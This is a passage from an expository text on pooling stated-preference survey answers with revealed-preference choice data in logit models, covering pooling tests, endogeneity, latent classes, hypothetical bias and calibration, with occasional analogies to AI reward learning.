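$$P_n = \int \prod_t P(i_t \mid \theta_n)\, f(\theta_n)\, d\theta_n,$$

where $i_t$ is her choice on occasion $t$ and $f$ describes how the weights are distributed in the population. The integral has no simple solution, so the software approximates it. It draws a set of weights from $f$, calculates the logit probability of each of her choices under those weights, and multiplies the probabilities together. It repeats this several hundred times and averages the results. The same draw applies to all her choices, so a commuter who strongly prefers cars prefers them in every answer.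 The analyst estimates the average and the spread of the weights instead of a single value for each. She can also add random terms for particular options, to capture tastes for driving, say, that the measured attributes don't explain.

Hensher and colleagues fitted both models to data from commuters in six Australian capital cities. Each commuter described their current commute and one alternative, then chose among driving alone, sharing a car and two kinds of public transport in hypothetical scenarios, some of which included new light rail lines or busways. With the nested logit trick, an hour of travel time was worth $3.81 in a car and $5.85 on public transport. With the mixed logit, it was worth $7.87 in a car and $4.77 on public transport. A planner using the first model would therefore conclude that commuters would pay more to save time on public transport than in a car, while a planner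 using the second would conclude the opposite.

The mixed logit fitted much better, with a log-likelihood of −2,325 against −2,668. The estimates depend heavily on the model, but it is hard to say how much of the change in values came from dropping the incorrect assumption that repeated answers are independent. The new model also let the weights vary between people, added random terms for the two car options and dropped the separate survey constants. In the nested logit that Hensher and colleagues report, the scale also differs between car and public transport instead of between survey and real choices.

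Whitehead and Lew found a similar dependence among 204 people who fish off Southeast Alaska. Their RP data recorded which sites these anglers visited, but catch rates did not vary within a site, so the RP data alone could not show that halibut catches mattered. The survey varied the catch, but respondents' answers hardly depended on cost. When Whitehead and Lew combined the two sources with the nested logit trick, the joint weights resembled those from the RP data. With a mixed logit, the catch weights resembled those from the survey, and the cost weight was only about half as large as in the RP data.

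The way they prepared the data may have contributed. To give the sources equal numbers of observations, they entered each angler's most visited site four times, which removed any variation between her trips. They suggest that this made the real choices look artificially consistent. It also makes their study an extreme case of treating repeated choices as new information.

### When past choices affect survey answers

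A person's actual choice can also influence her survey answers directly. A commuter who drives to work may tick "car" in a hypothetical scenario because she is used to it, even if the bus in that scenario would suit her better. Hensher and colleagues call this reference dependence and model it by adding a term to the survey utilities that depends on the person's actual choice.

The effect may be positive because of habit, reluctance to try something else, or having learned that the present option is safe. It may also be negative if people like variety or are frustrated with the present option, such as a train that is always late. Because the direction may differ between people, Hensher and colleagues let the term vary between commuters. They found no significant effect in the Australian data.

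Lasting tastes are easy to mistake for habit. Someone who loves driving will choose the car both on the road and in the survey, even if the first choice has no influence on the second. In a model that gives everyone the same weights, this agreement may look like habit. A mixed logit can allow for lasting differences in taste, so it is better suited to estimating the effect of habit, but the estimate still depends on specifying those differences correctly.

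The problem is worst when the survey builds its questions around what people already do. Alsaleh, Farooq and Patterson (2026), in *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada*, tracked the journeys of 100 people in Toronto and Montréal with a phone app. After some trips, the app described an alternative way to travel and asked whether the person would switch next time or travel as before. People can easily imagine this choice because they have just made the trip. In 52.6% of the answers, people kept their present mode. They may have done so out of inertia, or because that mode was the best one available. The study's joint model has no term for the influence of the actual choice, so it explains all these answers by attributes and general tastes.

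### Forecasting demand for alternative-fuel cars

The Californian vehicle study by Brownstone and colleagues is a good test of what joint estimation changes, because the survey and market data implied different preferences for several attributes. The SP data were 4,656 households' choices among six hypothetical vehicles. Each household answered two such questions, but the researchers had been able to clean and code only the first, so the SP data contained no repeated answers from the same household. The RP data were 607 purchases.

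Calculating logit probabilities over all 689 vehicle categories was too slow, so Brownstone and colleagues compared each purchase with a sample of the others. Simple random samples produced estimates with an absurdly strong preference for new cars, because new vehicles made up 46% of purchases but only 52 of the categories, and a random sample of 30 usually had only one or two of them. The researchers instead used sets of 28 vehicles, with seven from each of four age groups. This kind of sampling is known to work for a plain logit model. Its effects on a mixed logit were unclear, although larger samples gave no sign of a systematic error.

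When Brownstone and colleagues fitted the two sources separately, sports cars had a positive weight in the survey and a negative one in the market data. The researchers suggest that people indulge themselves when they don't have to pay. Survey respondents also preferred cleaner cars, while actual buyers seemed to prefer dirtier ones. This apparent preference for dirtier cars is almost certainly spurious, because clean-air rules had tightened over the years, so emissions in the market data were almost perfectly correlated with a vehicle's age.

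After testing which weights could be common to both sources, they settled on a joint model with several kinds of term:

| Terms in the joint model | Estimated from | Used in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Price, running cost, range, acceleration, top speed | Both, with shared weights | Shared weight |
| Body types, such as sports car or van | Each source separately | RP weight |
| Emissions | Each source separately | SP weight |
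| Number of models on sale, imported or not, age | RP only | RP weight |
| Fuel type, availability of refuelling stations | SP only | SP weight |

Emissions are an exception to the rule of giving the revealed-preference (RP) equation priority in forecasting. Brownstone and colleagues had emissions weights from both sources but used the survey's, despite its possible bias, because the RP weight was implausible. The RP equation should take priority only where the market data can identify the effect.

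The survey's scale factor was 0.45 in the plain logit version of the joint model and 1.63 in the mixed logit version. Both versions used the same data, but the plain logit treated every difference in taste as noise. Only the survey included electric, natural-gas and methanol vehicles, and households disagreed strongly about them, which made the survey look noisy. Once the mixed logit allowed tastes for each fuel to vary, the survey's remaining noise was smaller than that in the purchase data. A scale factor therefore depends on the rest of the model, and a low one is weak evidence that respondents were careless.

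Brownstone and colleagues then forecast sales for a market of 37 new vehicles, using official projections of what manufacturers would offer in 1998. Adding up their forecasts by type of vehicle gives these market shares:

| | Survey only, plain logit | Survey only, mixed logit | Joint, plain logit | Joint, mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All non-gasoline vehicles | 20% | 42% | 6% | 18% |
| Electric vehicles alone | 8% | 17% | 0.6% | 7% |
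| Sports cars | 16% | 12% | 5% | 6% |
| Sport utility vehicles | 25% | 17% | 10% | 9% |

Adding the purchase data cut the predicted share of non-gasoline vehicles by more than half in both choice models. Brownstone and colleagues attribute the differences between the survey-only and joint forecasts to the body-type weights, which the joint models took from the purchase data. The number of vehicle models on sale probably also contributed. Buyers in the purchase data chose more often from categories with many vehicle models, and most of the alternative-fuel categories in the forecast had only one. According to the plain logit estimates, a category with 20 vehicle models sells about nine times as well as an otherwise identical category with one. The survey could not have shown this effect because it described individual vehicles.

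Moving from plain to mixed logit had an equally large effect in the opposite direction. In the mixed logit, the average household disliked electric vehicles, but tastes varied so widely that about two in five households would have preferred one to a gasoline car with the same measured attributes. In the forecast, those households buy electric cars even when the cars have a short range. A plain logit misses these buyers because it assigns the average taste to everyone in the same circumstances.

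The joint forecasts look more sensible, especially for sports cars, but Brownstone and colleagues judged them by plausibility and did not compare them with later sales. The scenario left out used cars and the cost of replacing batteries. Both omissions favoured alternative fuels, so the overall share of 18% was probably too high even if the weights were right.

### Predicting choices the model has not seen

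Several researchers have tested joint models more strictly by setting some real choices aside and checking how well a model fitted to the remaining data predicts them. A joint model can beat a survey-only model on this test simply because it was fitted to real purchases. To find out whether the survey data improves the predictions, the analyst has to compare the joint model with one fitted to behavior alone.

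Swait and Andrews (2003), in *Enriching Scanner Panel Models with Choice Experiments*, made the second comparison for liquid laundry detergent. They combined shoppers' recorded purchases with a choice experiment, and the joint model predicted held-out data significantly better than the model based on purchases alone. This supports using surveys even where market data are plentiful.

Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg (2008), in *Reality Check*, studied minivans with data from General Motors. The survey had 199 respondents, each of whom made 12 choices among three minivans, and the market data covered several thousand buyers. Different people took part in the two sources, and buyers might have had different needs from respondents. Feit and colleagues therefore did not assume that average preferences were the same. They assumed instead that people with the same characteristics have the same preferences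 on average:

$$\theta_n = \theta_0 + \Delta d_n + \nu_n$$

Here $d_n$ lists the characteristics of person $n$, such as whether she has children, and $\nu_n$ is the part of her preferences that those characteristics don't explain. The baseline $\theta_0$ and the matrix Δ, which maps characteristics to preferences, are the same for both sources. A developer whose labellers and demonstrators are different people could make the same assumption if she knew enough about both groups.

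For 4,514 held-out purchases, Feit and colleagues calculated the average probability that each model gave to the minivan actually bought. They used a geometric average, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The average was 11.7% for the joint model, 8.6% for a joint model without buyer characteristics, and 7.0% for the survey-only model. Using each minivan's market share as its probability, without modeling preferences, gave 8.4%, so the survey-only model predicted purchases worse than this baseline.

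Most of the joint model's advantage thus depended on the characteristics, but General Motors had collected the most useful ones through a questionnaire sent after the purchase. Buyers ticked their reasons for choosing the car, such as the warranty or the luggage space. Someone who has just bought a minivan with a famous warranty is likely to tick that reason, but a company forecasting next year's sales does not have this information. Feit and colleagues also report no model fitted to purchases and characteristics without the survey, so their results show that adding market data improved on the survey alone, but not how much adding the survey improved on market data alone.

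Ellickson, Lovett and Ranjan came closer to a real forecast in *Product launches with new attributes*. They linked survey choices to long, detailed purchase records from a sample of the target population, then predicted purchases made months later. Including the purchase records made the survey-based predictions more accurate.

In the Canadian study, adding survey data barely changed how well the model predicted actual trips. Alsaleh and colleagues had 14,502 recorded trips and only 622 survey answers. Their plain logit model correctly predicted the mode of 82.0% of held-out trips without the survey and 81.8% with it. The estimated value of an hour's travel fell slightly, from 28.3 to 26.0 Canadian dollars. Small changes are expected when there are so many recorded trips. The held-out trips came from the same 100 people as the rest of the data, which makes them easier to predict than strangers'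 trips.

The survey's scale factor in this model was 0.298. It rose to 0.491 when Alsaleh and colleagues kept only the trips that had triggered a survey question, and they conclude that the imbalance between 14,502 trips and 622 answers had made the survey look noisier than it was. It seems at least as likely that the factor rose because this restriction removed many easily predicted trips. About half of all recorded trips were walks, mostly very short ones, and most people will predictably walk 400 metres. The app asked mainly about longer car and transit trips, where the choice is less obvious. Removing the easy cases would make the real choices look noisier and so raise the survey's relative scale, whatever the sample sizes.

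The survey was included to cover e-scooters and shared electric bikes, which did not appear in the trip records. Alsaleh and colleagues found that the constant for these modes was not significantly different from zero, and concluded that travellers have no inherent objection to them. But people chose these modes in only about 25 survey answers (4%). The estimated constant was −1.29, equivalent at the model's cost weight to adding about 16 dollars to the price of every ride, compared with going by car. With so few answers, the true penalty could be zero or much larger, and the 14,502 recorded trips cannot narrow that range.

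## Testing whether the two sources share the same preferences

The software will fit a joint model even if people's weights differ between the two sources, so analysts usually test whether the weights are the same. Most use a version of the test that Swait and Louviere published in 1993.

### The likelihood-ratio test

The analyst fits three models: one to the RP data, one to the SP data, and a joint model with shared weights and a free scale factor. The joint model cannot fit better than the two separate models combined, because it has to explain both sources with one set of weights. The question is whether it fits so much worse that chance is an unlikely explanation. The test statistic is twice the log-likelihood lost by sharing:

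$$LR = 2\,[(L_{RP} + L_{SP}) - L_{joint}]$$

If the weights are the same and the choices are independent, this number approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. The degrees of freedom are the net number of parameters that sharing removes. Sharing $K$ weights removes $K$ parameters but adds one, μ, so there are $K-1$ degrees of freedom, which is zero for a single shared weight. Because μ is left free, the test does not count a difference in noise as a difference in preferences.

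Morikawa and colleagues did not publish this test for their rail study, but their results table contains the numbers it needs:

| Model | Log-likelihood | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RP only | −149.25 | 6 |
| SP only | −271.18 | 7 |
| Joint | −427.59 | 10 |

The separate models add up to −420.43, so sharing costs 7.16 and the statistic is about 14.3. There are 6 + 7 − 10 = 3 degrees of freedom, for which the 5% threshold is 7.8. If the weights were truly the same, a value as high as 14.3 would turn up about once in 400 studies. The test therefore rejects equal weights, even though the model already gave each source its own constants. (Another log-likelihood in the same table is off by exactly 1. A slip of that size in the joint fit could lower the statistic to 12.3, which is still a rejection.)

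This result is only indicative because the formula treats the 434 survey answers as independent, although they came from 114 people. With nearly four answers per person, it is quite possible that this inflated the statistic by a factor of 1.9, which would be enough to remove the rejection.

Comparing the weights one by one suggests where the trouble lies:

| Weight | RP | SP | SP ÷ RP |
|---|---|---|---|
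| Main journey time, business trips | −0.458 | −0.370 | 0.81 |
| Time to and from the station, business trips | −0.973 | 0.232 | −0.24 |
| Cost, leisure trips | −0.402 | −0.336 | 0.84 |
| Cost, business trips | −0.300 | −0.887 | 2.96 |

If the sources differed only in noise, the ratios in the last column would all be equal, apart from sampling error. Two of them are close to 0.8 and the other two are far from it, although the estimates behind those two are imprecise.

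### Sharing only some of the weights

An analyst who finds this pattern can keep the joint model by using partial pooling. She gives each mismatched attribute a separate weight in each source and shares the other weights across sources, as Brownstone and colleagues did for body types and emissions.

In the rail study, partial pooling might well have changed the forecast. The joint model's scale factor of 1.33 looks like a compromise between ratios of about 0.8 and 3. If the analyst had shared only the two weights that agree, and μ had come out near 0.82, the survey's weight of 0.70 on having more high-grade trains would have converted to about 0.85 on the RP scale, compared with the 0.52 that Morikawa and colleagues used. The 0.85 is rough, because refitting the model would shift every estimate a little. But the example shows that wrongly sharing a weight can distort the value of something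 only the survey measured, because the conversion depends on μ.

Partial pooling has its own risk, because an analyst who picks the weights to share after seeing which ones match will sometimes pick weights that match by luck. In the rail example, the two remaining weights would leave only one degree of freedom for checking whether they match.

A rejection also doesn't always justify keeping the sources apart. With enough data, the test will reject equal weights over differences too small to matter. In the laundry detergent study, *Enriching Scanner Panel Models with Choice Experiments*, the test rejected equal weights too, but the joint model predicted held-out purchases better than a model of purchases alone. *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity* (Helveston, Feit and Michalek, 2018) includes that study in its review of 29 that combined the two kinds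 of data.

### When both sources are wrong in the same way

Only one of the 29 studies considered endogeneity, which is correlation between an observed attribute and something unobserved that also drives choice. Car styling is a typical cause. Buyers like stylish cars and manufacturers charge more for them, but analysts rarely have a measure of style. A model fitted to sales records without one underestimates how much buyers dislike high prices, because it can't account for the expensive cars they bought for their style.

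Nobody knows the true weights behind real purchases, so Helveston and colleagues simulated buyers whose weights they had set themselves. A simulated buyer's utility for a product was

$$U = \mu(\theta x + z - p) + \varepsilon,$$

where $p$ is the price, $x$ is an attribute the analyst observes and $z$ is a hidden quality such as styling. Because the weight on price is fixed at −1, θ is the amount of money that one unit of $x$ is worth. Its true value in the market was 1. Each market data set had 1,000 purchases, every one from a different set of 15 products. Each survey had 1,500 answers, every one a choice among three products with no hidden quality.

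The analyst in the simulation fits a model without $z$. If hidden quality is unrelated to price, omitting it mostly adds noise. In the endogenous cases, their correlation was 0.5, so each extra unit of price came with half a unit more hidden quality on average. Buyers then appear to lose only 0.5 from each unit of price, and the estimate of θ is roughly 1/0.5 = 2, double the true value.

Helveston and colleagues also varied the survey so that respondents valued $x$ at 0.5, 1, or 2 times its market value. They simulated each of the six combinations 1,000 times and ran the pooling test at the 10% level, so it should reject pooling about 10% of the time when the sources agree.

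| Market data | Value of $x$ in the survey | Effect of pooling on the estimate of θ | Test rejects (1,000 choice sets) | Test rejects (one choice set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not endogenous | Half | Pulls it below the truth | 100% | 88% |
| Not endogenous | Correct | Keeps it correct | 11% | 81% |
| Not endogenous | Double | Pulls it above the truth | 100% | 92% |
| Endogenous | Half | Two errors partly cancel | 100% | 97% |
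| Endogenous | Correct | Reduces the market data's error | 100% | 85% |
| Endogenous | Double | Leaves it at about double | 12% | 80% |

With 1,000 choice sets, the test works as intended when the market data are sound. It goes wrong when they are endogenous. If the survey doubles the value of $x$ as well, both sources put θ near 2, and the test rejects only 12% of the time. The analyst pools two wrong answers and ends up more confident in them. In the other two endogenous cases, the pooled estimate is closer to the truth than the market data alone, yet the test rejects every time. (When the survey is correct, of course, using it alone would be better still.)

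The test measures agreement, and sources can agree without being right. Plotting one set of weights against the other has the same blind spot.

The matching errors are somewhat contrived. When Helveston and colleagues increased the weight on hidden quality from 1 to 1.5, the market error grew larger than the survey error, and the test mostly rejected the hypothesis of shared preferences. In reward learning, though, errors may match without a coincidence, because labellers and demonstrators often work from the same instructions. If those instructions put too much weight on confident answers, the comparisons and demonstrations will too, and the test will not detect the error.

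### Many choices from few options

The test fails differently in the last column of the table, where all 1,000 buyers chose from the same 15 products, much as new-car buyers in a given year choose from the same models. It rejects at least 80% of the time in every case, even when the sources share the same weights and neither is biased.

This happens because hidden quality is no longer independent from one purchase to the next. If one product is especially stylish, that affects all 1,000 choices. The data contain only 15 draws of hidden quality, but the logit model treats the unexplained part of each purchase as a new draw. It therefore overstates how precisely the market data estimate θ, which makes an ordinary chance gap between the sources look like a real difference. In the ideal case, the rejection rate falls towards 10% as the number of choice sets rises to 1,000, but adding more buyers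 doesn't help. A developer with thousands of labels on the same few pairs of answers should expect the same false rejections.

An analyst can try to remove the endogeneity before testing, for example by giving each product its own alternative-specific constant to absorb its hidden quality. This requires products to appear in several choice sets at different prices while their hidden quality stays the same. Helveston and colleagues simulated data that met these conditions, and the method worked well with ten choice sets of five products. The test rejected shared preferences 9% of the time when the survey was correct and 100% of the time when the survey doubled the value of $x$.

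With three choice sets of two products, the test detected the doubled value only 23% of the time. Estimating the constants used most of the information in the market data, so the remaining estimates were too imprecise to show a difference from the survey. With few choice sets, the test can therefore reject weights that are equal, and after a correction it can miss a real difference.

### How much each source contributes

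In that last example, the pooled estimate comes almost entirely from the survey, and nothing in the usual output would warn the analyst. Helveston and colleagues propose a simple measure of this. For each shared weight $k$, the analyst calculates the Fisher information in each source, which is how sharply that source's log-likelihood curves around the pooled estimate. A sharp curve means that the data strongly favor values close by. The survey's share of the total is

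$$\omega_k = \frac{I_k^{SP}}{I_k^{SP} + I_k^{RP}}.$$

A value near 1 means the survey determines the weight, and a value near 0 means the market data do. Sample sizes are a poor guide to which source has more influence, since a few hundred answers to a well-designed survey can affect the weight more than thousands of purchases from one unchanging set of products.

In the fourth case in the table, a survey value that is too low offsets a market value that is too high. The measure also shows that how far these errors cancel depends on the number of survey answers. ω was 0.41 with 750 answers, 0.64 with 1,500, and 0.81 with 3,000, by which point the pooled estimate had moved well towards the survey's.

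ω relies on the same assumption of independent errors as the test, so it probably overstates how informative market data are when they come from few choice sets. But it takes little computation, and a developer pooling comparisons with demonstrations ought to calculate it for every part of the reward she can isolate.

### When only some people are consistent

The pooling test gives one verdict for everybody. Jeon and Herriges (2016), in *Combining Revealed Preference Data with Stated Preference Data*, allow for the possibility that some people answer surveys in line with their behavior and others don't. They use a latent class model, which divides people into groups without being told who belongs where. If $s$ is the share of consistent people, the likelihood of person $n$'s choices is

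$$L_n = s\,L_n^{\text{same}} + (1-s)\,L_n^{\text{different}}.$$

The first term uses one set of weights for her real and survey choices, with a free scale factor. The second uses separate weights for each source.

The estimation starts with $s$ at 0.5 and calculates the probability that each person is consistent, given her choices. If those choices are three times as probable under the shared weights as under the other set, that probability is 75%. The estimation then refits both sets of weights, counting each person in proportion to these probabilities, resets $s$ to the average of these probabilities, and repeats until the estimates settle.

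Jeon and Herriges applied the latent class model to two Canadian studies of moose hunters. In Alberta, 271 hunters attended meetings where they reported their trips to 14 hunting areas and answered 16 hypothetical questions, each a choice between two invented areas and staying at home. Two earlier analyses of these data had reached opposite conclusions about whether the sources agreed. The model placed 51% of these hunters in the consistent group, compared with 34% of the 532 licence holders in a similar Saskatchewan study.

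There is good reason to distrust these percentages. In Alberta, fitting the two sources separately improved the log-likelihood by 41 points over full pooling, and the latent class model improved it by another 524. Inconsistency between the sources can hardly explain the second gain, since separate models already allow for it. Most of that gain probably comes from allowing for two groups with different tastes, so the model may be sorting hunters by taste as much as by consistency.

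A simulation in Jeon and Herriges's appendix supports this suspicion. They generated hunters whose tastes varied within the consistent and inconsistent groups, then fitted the model that ignores this variation. The model's average estimate of the share of consistent hunters was 39% when the true share was 10%, and 57% when it was 90%. The estimates from the real data, 34% and 51%, are close to what the model produces almost regardless of the true share.

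The money values also give reason for caution. In Saskatchewan, the estimated loss from closing one hunting zone was about $15 per trip in the fully pooled model, $38 for the inconsistent group and $299 for the consistent group. The last figure is higher than the average cost of travelling to a zone, which was $251.

The latent class model is still useful if its assumptions hold. In simulations without the extra variation in taste, with 1,000 hunters split evenly between the groups, its error in valuing a closed site averaged 5%. Treating everyone as consistent gave an error of 33%, and treating everyone as inconsistent gave 35%. Jeon and Herriges also hoped to learn who the inconsistent people are, so that later surveys could be designed with them in mind, but none of the personal characteristics recorded in Alberta predicted which group a hunter belonged to.

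### Using each source to predict the other

For many purposes, whether two sets of weights lead to the same choices matters more than whether they are identical. Volinskiy, Adamowicz and Veeman (2011) measure this in *Predicting versus testing*. They set aside some participants from each source and fit the same kind of model to each source's remaining participants. For every held-out choice that the source's own model predicts correctly, they check whether the other source's model predicts it too.

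Suppose the survey model correctly predicts five held-out survey choices, and the RP model correctly predicts three of those five. The RP model correctly predicts three held-out real choices, and the survey model correctly predicts two of those three. Cross-forecasting accuracy is then (3 + 2)/(5 + 3) = 0.625. The measure uses only each model's top-ranked option, so differences in scale don't affect it.

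Volinskiy and colleagues tested this in a 2005 experiment in Edmonton, where 230 people each received a bottle of oil made from genetically modified canola and could trade it for others. The bottles differed in price, country of origin and what the label disclosed about genetic modification. The experimenters picked one of each person's trades at random and carried it out for real. Two years later, 201 other people did the same tasks hypothetically.

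The two groups' preferences differed greatly by the usual standards. In the version with one alternative bottle, a simple logit put the value of Canadian origin at $2.69 in the survey and $0.34 in the real trades. Likelihood-ratio tests strongly rejected the hypothesis that the two groups had equal weights. Yet cross-forecasting accuracy for the simple logit was between 0.85 and 0.95.

Those high figures mean little, because the measure counts only choices that a source's own model predicts correctly, and the simple logit predicted few correctly. With two bottles to choose from, it was right between 28% and 48% of the time, which is worse than chance. Reversing the predictions that were right 28% of the time would make them right 72% of the time, so the errors must have a systematic cause beyond noise.

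The mixed logit model correctly predicted 67% to 81% of choices in the source it was fitted to, and its cross-forecasting accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.86. The likelihood-ratio test still rejected equal weights. Volinskiy and colleagues conclude that hypothetical bias was present but probably confined to some participants, much as the latent class model supposes. However, they could run only ten repetitions with the mixed logit, and accuracy varied a lot between them.

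Very different money values can still lead to similar predictions. Whether Canadian origin is worth $2.69 or $0.34, people will take the Canadian bottle when it costs the same as an otherwise identical one. The predictions differ only when the Canadian bottle costs more, and the experiment's price differences were 50 cents or a dollar. Cross-forecasting is therefore practical for choices like those in the data, but misleading for setting a price.

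This measure of agreement also lacks a natural benchmark. Volinskiy and colleagues compare their figures with random guessing, but even two quite different models will agree on easy choices. A fairer comparison would fit one model to each half of the data from a single source and see how often the two models match. If those two models match 80% of the time, a 75% match between sources is a good result.

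Cross-forecasting is perhaps the easiest of these methods to apply to neural reward models, which have no short list of weights to compare. A developer could train one model on comparisons and another on demonstrations, then count how often each reproduces the other's correct predictions on held-out data. But held-out answers resemble the training data, and two reward models can agree on nearly all of them. They may still disagree about the unusual answers that reinforcement learning would find when it searches for the highest scores.

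## What to do when survey answers and behavior disagree

A pooling test can show an analyst that survey answers and real choices imply different weights, but it cannot show her which of them to correct. Suppose that, after she has allowed for noise, the survey implies that travellers would pay 2,400 yen to save an hour, while the ticket records imply 1,600. Write $v$ for what the hour is truly worth to them and $b$ for the bias in each source:

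$$v + b^{SP} = 2{,}400, \qquad v + b^{RP} = 1{,}600$$

Subtracting eliminates $v$ and gives $b^{SP} - b^{RP} = 800$. Respondents may have exaggerated by 800 yen, the records may understate the value by 800, or both figures may be too low by different amounts. More data of the same kinds would measure the gap more precisely but would not help determine how far off each source is. For that, the analyst has to know something about how each source tends to go wrong.

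### How far survey answers miss

Researchers usually measure hypothetical bias by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they, or a similar group, actually pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 28 studies in which both amounts came from the same kind of question. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35. The mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were very large, the largest being 25.

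The ratio of stated to actual value was higher where the stated amounts were higher. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest regression, a stated value of about $7 goes with an actual payment of about $4, and a stated value of about $27 with a payment of about $10. Part of this pattern may be mechanical, because exaggeration raises both the stated value and the ratio. The ratios also depend on Murphy and colleagues' explicit assumption that cash payments measure true value, so any error in the payments would count as hypothetical bias.

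Most of that evidence comes from asking people to name a sum of money. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 studies of surveys in which people pick from a menu, the format choice modellers prefer. The results differed by field. Seven of the ten health studies found little or no bias, while 11 of the 18 consumer studies and 12 of the 14 transport studies found strong evidence of it. Environmental studies were mixed.

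In several of these studies, people overstated how likely they were to buy but did not misreport how they would trade one attribute against another. In an experiment on beef steaks, hypothetical answers overstated the chance of a purchase, but the amounts people would pay for better steak did not differ significantly between hypothetical and real choices. An experiment on salmon had the same result. When researchers asked for donations to restore land after wildfires, three times as many people agreed when the question was hypothetical as when they had to pay. In a logit model, this bias affects the constant for buying but does not change the ratios between the other weights. A forecaster who knows the real sales figures can correct the constant fairly easily.

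Survey answers can also be biased downwards. In transport, people often state a lower value of time than they act on. Krčál and colleagues compared hypothetical and real choices about unexpected waiting in a laboratory, and the stated value of time was 70% of the value when people really had to wait and real money was at stake. Haghani and colleagues list about ten transport studies in which the stated value was lower, including work on toll-road drivers by Small, Winston and Yan (2005). Haghani and colleagues suggest that people filling in a survey at home fail to imagine how much they will hate the traffic jam. An experiment on disgusting food fits this explanation, because people paid more to avoid eating it when the threat was real.

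Other causes depend on what the respondent thinks the survey is for. A driver who opposes a new toll road may reject every tolled route in the questionnaire, even if she would use the road once it opened. Someone who expects a company to set its price from her answers has a reason to understate what she would pay. Wanting to look good also affects answers. In one pair of experiments, people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher.

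Respondents may also not know how they will feel about something new. Araña and León used a survey to predict market shares for products that differed in the maker's social responsibility. The predictions were very accurate at first but then got worse, because real shares changed in ways that no one could predict from a single survey. Haghani and colleagues suggest surveying people about self-driving cars right after a test drive and comparing their answers with those of people who haven't had one.

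All these measurements depend on what the survey answers are compared with. Very few researchers observed people who did not know they were being watched. Most compared answers to a hypothetical survey with choices in an experiment using real money, or with people's own reports of what they had done. The health studies all compared statements and choices from the same people. People like to appear consistent, which may partly explain why the bias looks so small in those studies.

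### What can be wrong with behavior

Endogeneity, as in the example of stylish cars that cost more, is the problem with RP data that economists discuss most, but there are many others.

The analyst may not know what people thought they were choosing. Biswas, Bhat and Pinjari point out in *The use of pooled RP-SP choice data to simultaneously identify alternative attributes* that travel times in RP data are often computed between the centers of large zones, at assumed speeds, and that travellers' impressions differ even from good measurements. Suppose a toll lane saves 10 minutes, but a driver believes it saves 20 and would pay at most $3 to use it. The analyst divides $3 by 10 minutes and concludes that she values her time at $18 an hour. In a survey, she would again pay up to $3 to save 20 minutes, which comes to $9 an hour. She has been consistent and honest, yet the stated value is half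 the revealed one. Misperception of this kind could produce the typical transport result without any hypothetical bias.

The right figure depends on what the analyst needs it for. She should use $18 to predict toll revenue from measured travel times, as long as drivers keep their mistaken belief, and $9 to decide whether saving them ten minutes is worth the cost of a new road.

Biswas and colleagues use the survey to correct this. The times in a survey question are known exactly, so an analyst can estimate from the answers how much people care about time. Given that weight, the analyst can infer from their real choices what travel times they must have had in mind. They show that in most of the cases they examine, these times can be worked out for all but one of the available modes, and they apply the method to commuters in Bengaluru. But they have to assume that the weight on time is the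 same in the survey and the RP data. This attributes any disagreement about time to the RP data, so the method can't help determine whether the survey was at fault.

Habit is another problem. A commuter who has driven for ten years may never look at the timetable of a new bus, so her trips make her seem to dislike buses. Constraints can have the same effect. A man without a driving licence seems to dislike cars if the analyst wrongly counts driving among his options, and a woman who cannot afford to retire seems to prefer working. People also make mistakes, such as misreading a price per kilo. Random mistakes add noise, but when many people err in the same direction, the result looks just like a preference.

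Once an analyst has an opinion about which faults matter in her case, she can choose among several fixes, each based on a different assumption about what the survey got right.

### Recalibrating the survey to behavior

The most common solution is to rely on the survey for trade-offs between attributes and on behavior for everything else. Buckell and Hess (2019), in *Stubbing out hypothetical bias*, applied it to tobacco. They surveyed 2,031 American smokers and recent quitters, who each made 12 choices between a cigarette, an e-cigarette and neither. The products differed in price, flavor, nicotine and the years of life an average user would lose.

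For a market resembling the present one, the survey model predicted shares of 54.9% for cigarettes, 35.8% for e-cigarettes and 9.3% for neither. Data from a large national study put the first two at 66% and 20%, and other tobacco products at 14%. To close the gap, the analyst adjusts each option's constant $c_i$ by the logarithm of the ratio between the target share and the predicted one:

$$c_i^{\text{new}} = c_i + \ln\frac{\text{target share}_i}{\text{predicted share}_i}$$

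The adjustment adds $\ln(66/54.9) = 0.18$ for cigarettes and subtracts 0.58 for e-cigarettes. If everyone had the same preferences and faced the same options, one adjustment would reproduce the target shares exactly. Otherwise, the analyst recomputes the shares and repeats the adjustment a few times.

The scale also needs correcting, because respondents may react more strongly to everything in a survey, where nothing competes for their attention. Buckell and Hess asked people which products they used and what they paid, and treated these reports as RP data. Price, the only attribute the two sources shared, had a weight of −0.10 in the survey and −0.07 in the reported behavior, so the survey's scale relative to reported behavior, μ, was estimated at 1.43. The standard error was 0.38, so the estimate is compatible with values from about 0.7 to 2.2. One shared weight was also not enough to test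 whether the two sources differed only in scale.

An analyst without her own RP data can use a price elasticity from another study, which is the percentage change in an option's share when its price rises by 1%. Buckell and Hess's survey model implied an elasticity of −0.46 for e-cigarettes, but an earlier study of high-school students had found −0.54. Buckell and Hess therefore multiplied the model's scale by 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17, and repeated the adjustment until the model's elasticity matched the earlier estimate.

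The joint model implies that survey respondents were too sensitive to price, while the borrowed elasticity implies that they were not sensitive enough. Buckell and Hess prefer the joint model because that elasticity describes whether students used e-cigarettes at all, not which product they picked. An analyst who calibrates survey answers to behavior therefore still has to decide whose behavior to use and which measure of it.

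They then forecast what would happen if e-cigarettes turned out to be more harmful, costing users five years of life instead of two:

| Calibration | E-cigarette share, before → after | Cigarette share, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% → 25.3% | 54.9% → 63.9% |
| Scale only, borrowed elasticity | 35.1% → 23.3% | 57.5% → 68.0% |
| Scale only, joint model | 36.6% → 28.9% | 49.3% → 55.2% |
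| Constants only | 20.0% → 13.2% | 65.8% → 71.4% |
| Constants and joint-model scale | 20.0% → 15.8% | 65.9% → 69.4% |

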